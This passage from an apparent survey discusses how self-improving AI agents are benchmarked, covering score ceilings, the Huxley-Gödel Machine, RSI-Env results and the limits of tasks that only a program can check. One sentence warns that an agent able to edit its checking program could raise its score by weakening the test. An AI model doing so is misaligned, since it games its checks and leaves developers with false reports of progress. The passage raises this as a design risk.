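A fixed benchmark adds another limit. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that if quality starts at *V*₀ and can't exceed 1, the guaranteed gains from all future steps add up to at most 1 − *V*₀. An agent that starts at 20% can therefore gain at most 80 percentage points, however many steps it takes. Benchmark scores have a maximum, but programming ability may not, so an agent could keep improving after its score had stopped rising.

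Later systems use different methods to choose which version to build on. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform instead of by its own score. This method may find better starting points, but it still needs a test to score the descendants.

Agents that try to improve themselves without feedback from benchmarks get mixed results. In *RSI-Env* (2026), agents were given a broad goal, a goal for one type of skill, or feedback from benchmarks. With only a broad goal, one agent changed the software around its model and raised its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 65.2% to 73.2%, but its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell.

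Benchmark feedback helped most on Terminal-Bench, where agents complete tasks by typing commands. Given three tries per task, the agent solved 18.0% of tasks with that feedback and 9.0% with the broad goal. On SimpleQA, however, it scored 65.6% with benchmark feedback and 88.0% when its goal was to improve its knowledge. These results come from single runs on small tests. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the gap between 56.7% and 60.0% is one problem.

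Of the renewable sources, forecasting is too slow to directly guide an agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine. If each of its 80 steps took 50 days to score reliably, the run would take 11 years. Open problems are too difficult and expensive. One run of the Erdős benchmark costs about $20,000, and four of the five models solved nothing, so they would have received no signal.

Tasks that a setter writes and a computer checks are more practical than forecasts or open problems, because they give a result within seconds and can get harder as the agent improves. The agent must not be able to change the checking program, or it could raise its score by weakening the test. Its developers would also need separate tests that play no part in the selection, to find out whether the agent had become better at programming or only at the kinds of tasks its setter writes. Forecasts and open problems could serve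 as these separate tests, since they would be run only occasionally and speed would matter less.

### Work that no program can check

The main objection to all these methods is that they test only what someone can check, which is a small part of what people want from AI. A program can verify a factorisation, but not whether an essay is insightful or advice to a grieving friend is kind. *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) suggests that models are most useful on historical problems whose solutions someone can clearly prove or disprove. Deciphering a letter fits that description much better than explaining why its author wrote it.

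One reply is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on its own programming tasks, and its average mathematics score rose by 15.2 points. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on three tests of general reasoning from 26.3 to 31.2. But all of these tests have answer keys too, so they can't show that the models improved at tasks without answer keys.

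The gap may also grow. Developers can train models directly on tasks that a computer can check, so models may improve faster on those tasks than on others. A benchmark made up only of such tasks would then overstate how much models had improved in general.

The objection doesn't make the scores wrong for the abilities they cover, and many people care about those abilities, which include programming, mathematics and predicting events. Programs can also check parts of some other work. For example, a program can test whether a legal brief cites real cases and quotes them correctly, but not whether its argument would persuade a judge. Organisers still need lawyers who can tell a strong argument from a weak one.
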